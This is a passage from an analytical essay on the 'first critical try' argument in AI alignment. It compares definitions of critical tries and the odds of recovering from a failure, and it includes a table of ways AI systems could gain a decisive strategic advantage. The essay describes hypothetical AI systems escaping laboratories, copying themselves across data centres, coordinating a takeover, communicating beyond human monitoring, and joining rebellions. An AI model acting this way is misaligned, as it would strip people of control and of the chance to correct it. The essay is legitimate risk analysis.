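Yudkowsky answers that a large project can be one-shot even if its parts aren't. A new company can design many shoes and throw away the bad ones, but it has only one chance to succeed as a company. Similarly, he says, France didn't lose the war each time it lost a soldier. He counts plans for recovering from a failure as part of the project. If people hope that several superintelligences will keep one another in check, and the whole arrangement collapses, they don't get to try again.

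Counting this way is a problem because it can make premise 3 true by definition. Any failure that people recovered from becomes a setback within the attempt. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.9, people could describe the same world as giving humanity many attempts with a 30 percent chance of success each, or one attempt with an 81 percent chance. So no one can judge how great the danger is from "only one shot" without a claim about how likely people are to recover from a serious failure.

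The word "first" can still be useful. Kokotajlo treats it as a matter of degree, so a try is a first one to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything before it. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is a first try, but it is hardly a first try to send new astronauts up in a capsule whose design has already flown safely ten times.

People disagree more about "critical". One commenter asked whether any extinction problem wouldn't count as one-shot. Yudkowsky accepted that deflecting a giant asteroid soon before it hit the Earth would count as one-shot. Another commenter said that the asteroid only sets a deadline. If the first rocket misses and there is still time, people can launch a second, whereas a superintelligence might prevent a second attempt. The discussion produced at least three definitions of a critical try, and they give different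 answers for the endings in which everyone dies (A), AI rules survivors forever (B), and people win after a billion deaths (C).

| How it turns out | It kills humanity | It prevents further attempts | The result is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ending B | No | Yes | Yes, to most people |
| Ending C | No | No | Yes |
| Benevolent AI rule | No | Yes | Only to people who insist on self-government |

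Each definition fits one of the three meanings of recovery. A try that kills humanity is critical for survival, and one that prevents further attempts is critical for control. Under Kokotajlo's definition, a try is critical if failure would be unacceptable. This comes closest to the third meaning, though it also covers terrible losses from which humanity's prospects might recover.

People debating the one-chance argument can easily confuse three questions: whether everyone would die, whether survivors could try again, and whether survivors would live well. Suppose a sceptic argues that an AI system would keep people alive because doing so would take almost none of its resources. A defender replies that the survivors still couldn't try again. This is a good defence of premise 3, but if the defender began by saying that everyone would die, the sceptic has won that point. The sceptic then says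 that life under AI rule might be pleasant, which may be true but wouldn't give anyone a second attempt. Each reply is reasonable, but because the replies address different questions, each person may think the other is avoiding the issue.

Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar switch. He warns both that everyone will die and that nobody will get to try again, but his examples of two space probes and a conquered country support the second warning much better than the first.

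### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith avoids some of this confusion by defining a critical try as the first point at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how much has to go wrong before people lose.

| Kind of advantage | What it takes for AI systems to win | Could people correct a partial failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system tries to take over | No, because its attempt succeeds by definition |
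| Coordination | Several systems agree to take over together | Yes, if too few of them join in |
| Short-term correlation | Several systems seek power separately, within a short time | Only if people deal with the first ones very quickly |
| Long-term correlation | Several systems seek power separately, over a long time | Yes, because people have more time to notice and respond |

Premise 3 is strongest for a unilateral advantage. Once such a system acts, there is no partial failure to correct.

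A coordination advantage is harder to prevent. People may need one superintelligent system to guard their computers against another, and a third to supervise the guard. These systems might then be able to win together even though none could win alone, so Premise 1 can be true of AI systems as a group but false of each one. Carlsmith suggests keeping the systems from communicating in ways that people can't monitor, though he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

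Neither kind of correlation requires the systems to communicate. Suppose one system escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself across data centres, and an unrelated system does the same in another country. If the second escape comes six months later, people may already have regained full control from the first system, but if it comes a few days later, they have to fight both at once.

One failure can also cause the next. Carlsmith notes that a war or a natural disaster could make it a good time for many AI systems to seize power. An open rebellion by one system might do the same, as others joined it for a share of the spoils. Christiano, whom he quotes, expects that society will eventually be unable to recover if many automated systems fail together, and that the catastrophe would probably come during a crisis of this kind. If he is right, q falls as people hand more of the economy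 and the military over to AI, so a failure that people could correct this year might be permanent ten years later.

### When one success isn't enough

The retry formula assumes that a single success ends the danger. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next. Even if one generation is aligned, it may build a successor that isn't. If there were only one try, he would put the chance of success at about two thirds, even allowing for people's usual optimism about their own projects. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed only 44 percent of the time. He thinks that competition between companies and poor understanding of how AI works make the real odds much worse.

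The chance of correcting failures matters more when there are several tries. Suppose people have an even chance of recovering from each failure and can then repeat the failed step. The chance of getting through one step rises from 67 percent to 80 percent, and through both steps from 44 percent to 64 percent.

If the tries never ended, people would need the risk to shrink quickly. A commenter under *Irretrievability* pointed out that it isn't enough for the risk to fall in inverse proportion to the number of tries so far. If the risk is a half on the first try, a third on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on, the chance of getting through n tries is 1/(n + 1), which is 1 percent after 99 tries and keeps falling towards zero. But if the risks are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, the chance of getting through them all never falls below a half.

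Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the number of critical tries to be limited, because eventually people will either suffer a catastrophe or hand over to AI systems that can manage the rest. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence could easily align its successors. On this view, humanity only needs to keep the ability to correct its AI systems until it has some that no longer need correcting, and to judge correctly when it has them.

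### Losing control without trying anything

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a takeover. The first comment under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* argues that people could lose control before any AI system has a decisive strategic advantage. The commenter would include processes that people could stop but won't.

When control is lost gradually, there is no first attempt that has to succeed, which is an objection to the four-step argument. But it doesn't undermine the claim that a lasting loss of control is enough to rule out a second attempt, because people who had slowly become unable to change course would be as unable to try again as people who had lost a war.

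The advice for gradual loss of control is different, however. Before a critical try, the most useful thing people can do is test carefully, and wait if they aren't ready. With gradual loss, they get many chances to change course but may not notice which is the last. If they had a 5 percent chance of changing course each year for 20 years, and none after that, they would have a 64 percent chance of managing it in time. They could improve their odds by acting in more of those years, or by keeping the option open for longer, for instance by making sure enough people still knew how to run farms, power stations and governments without AI.
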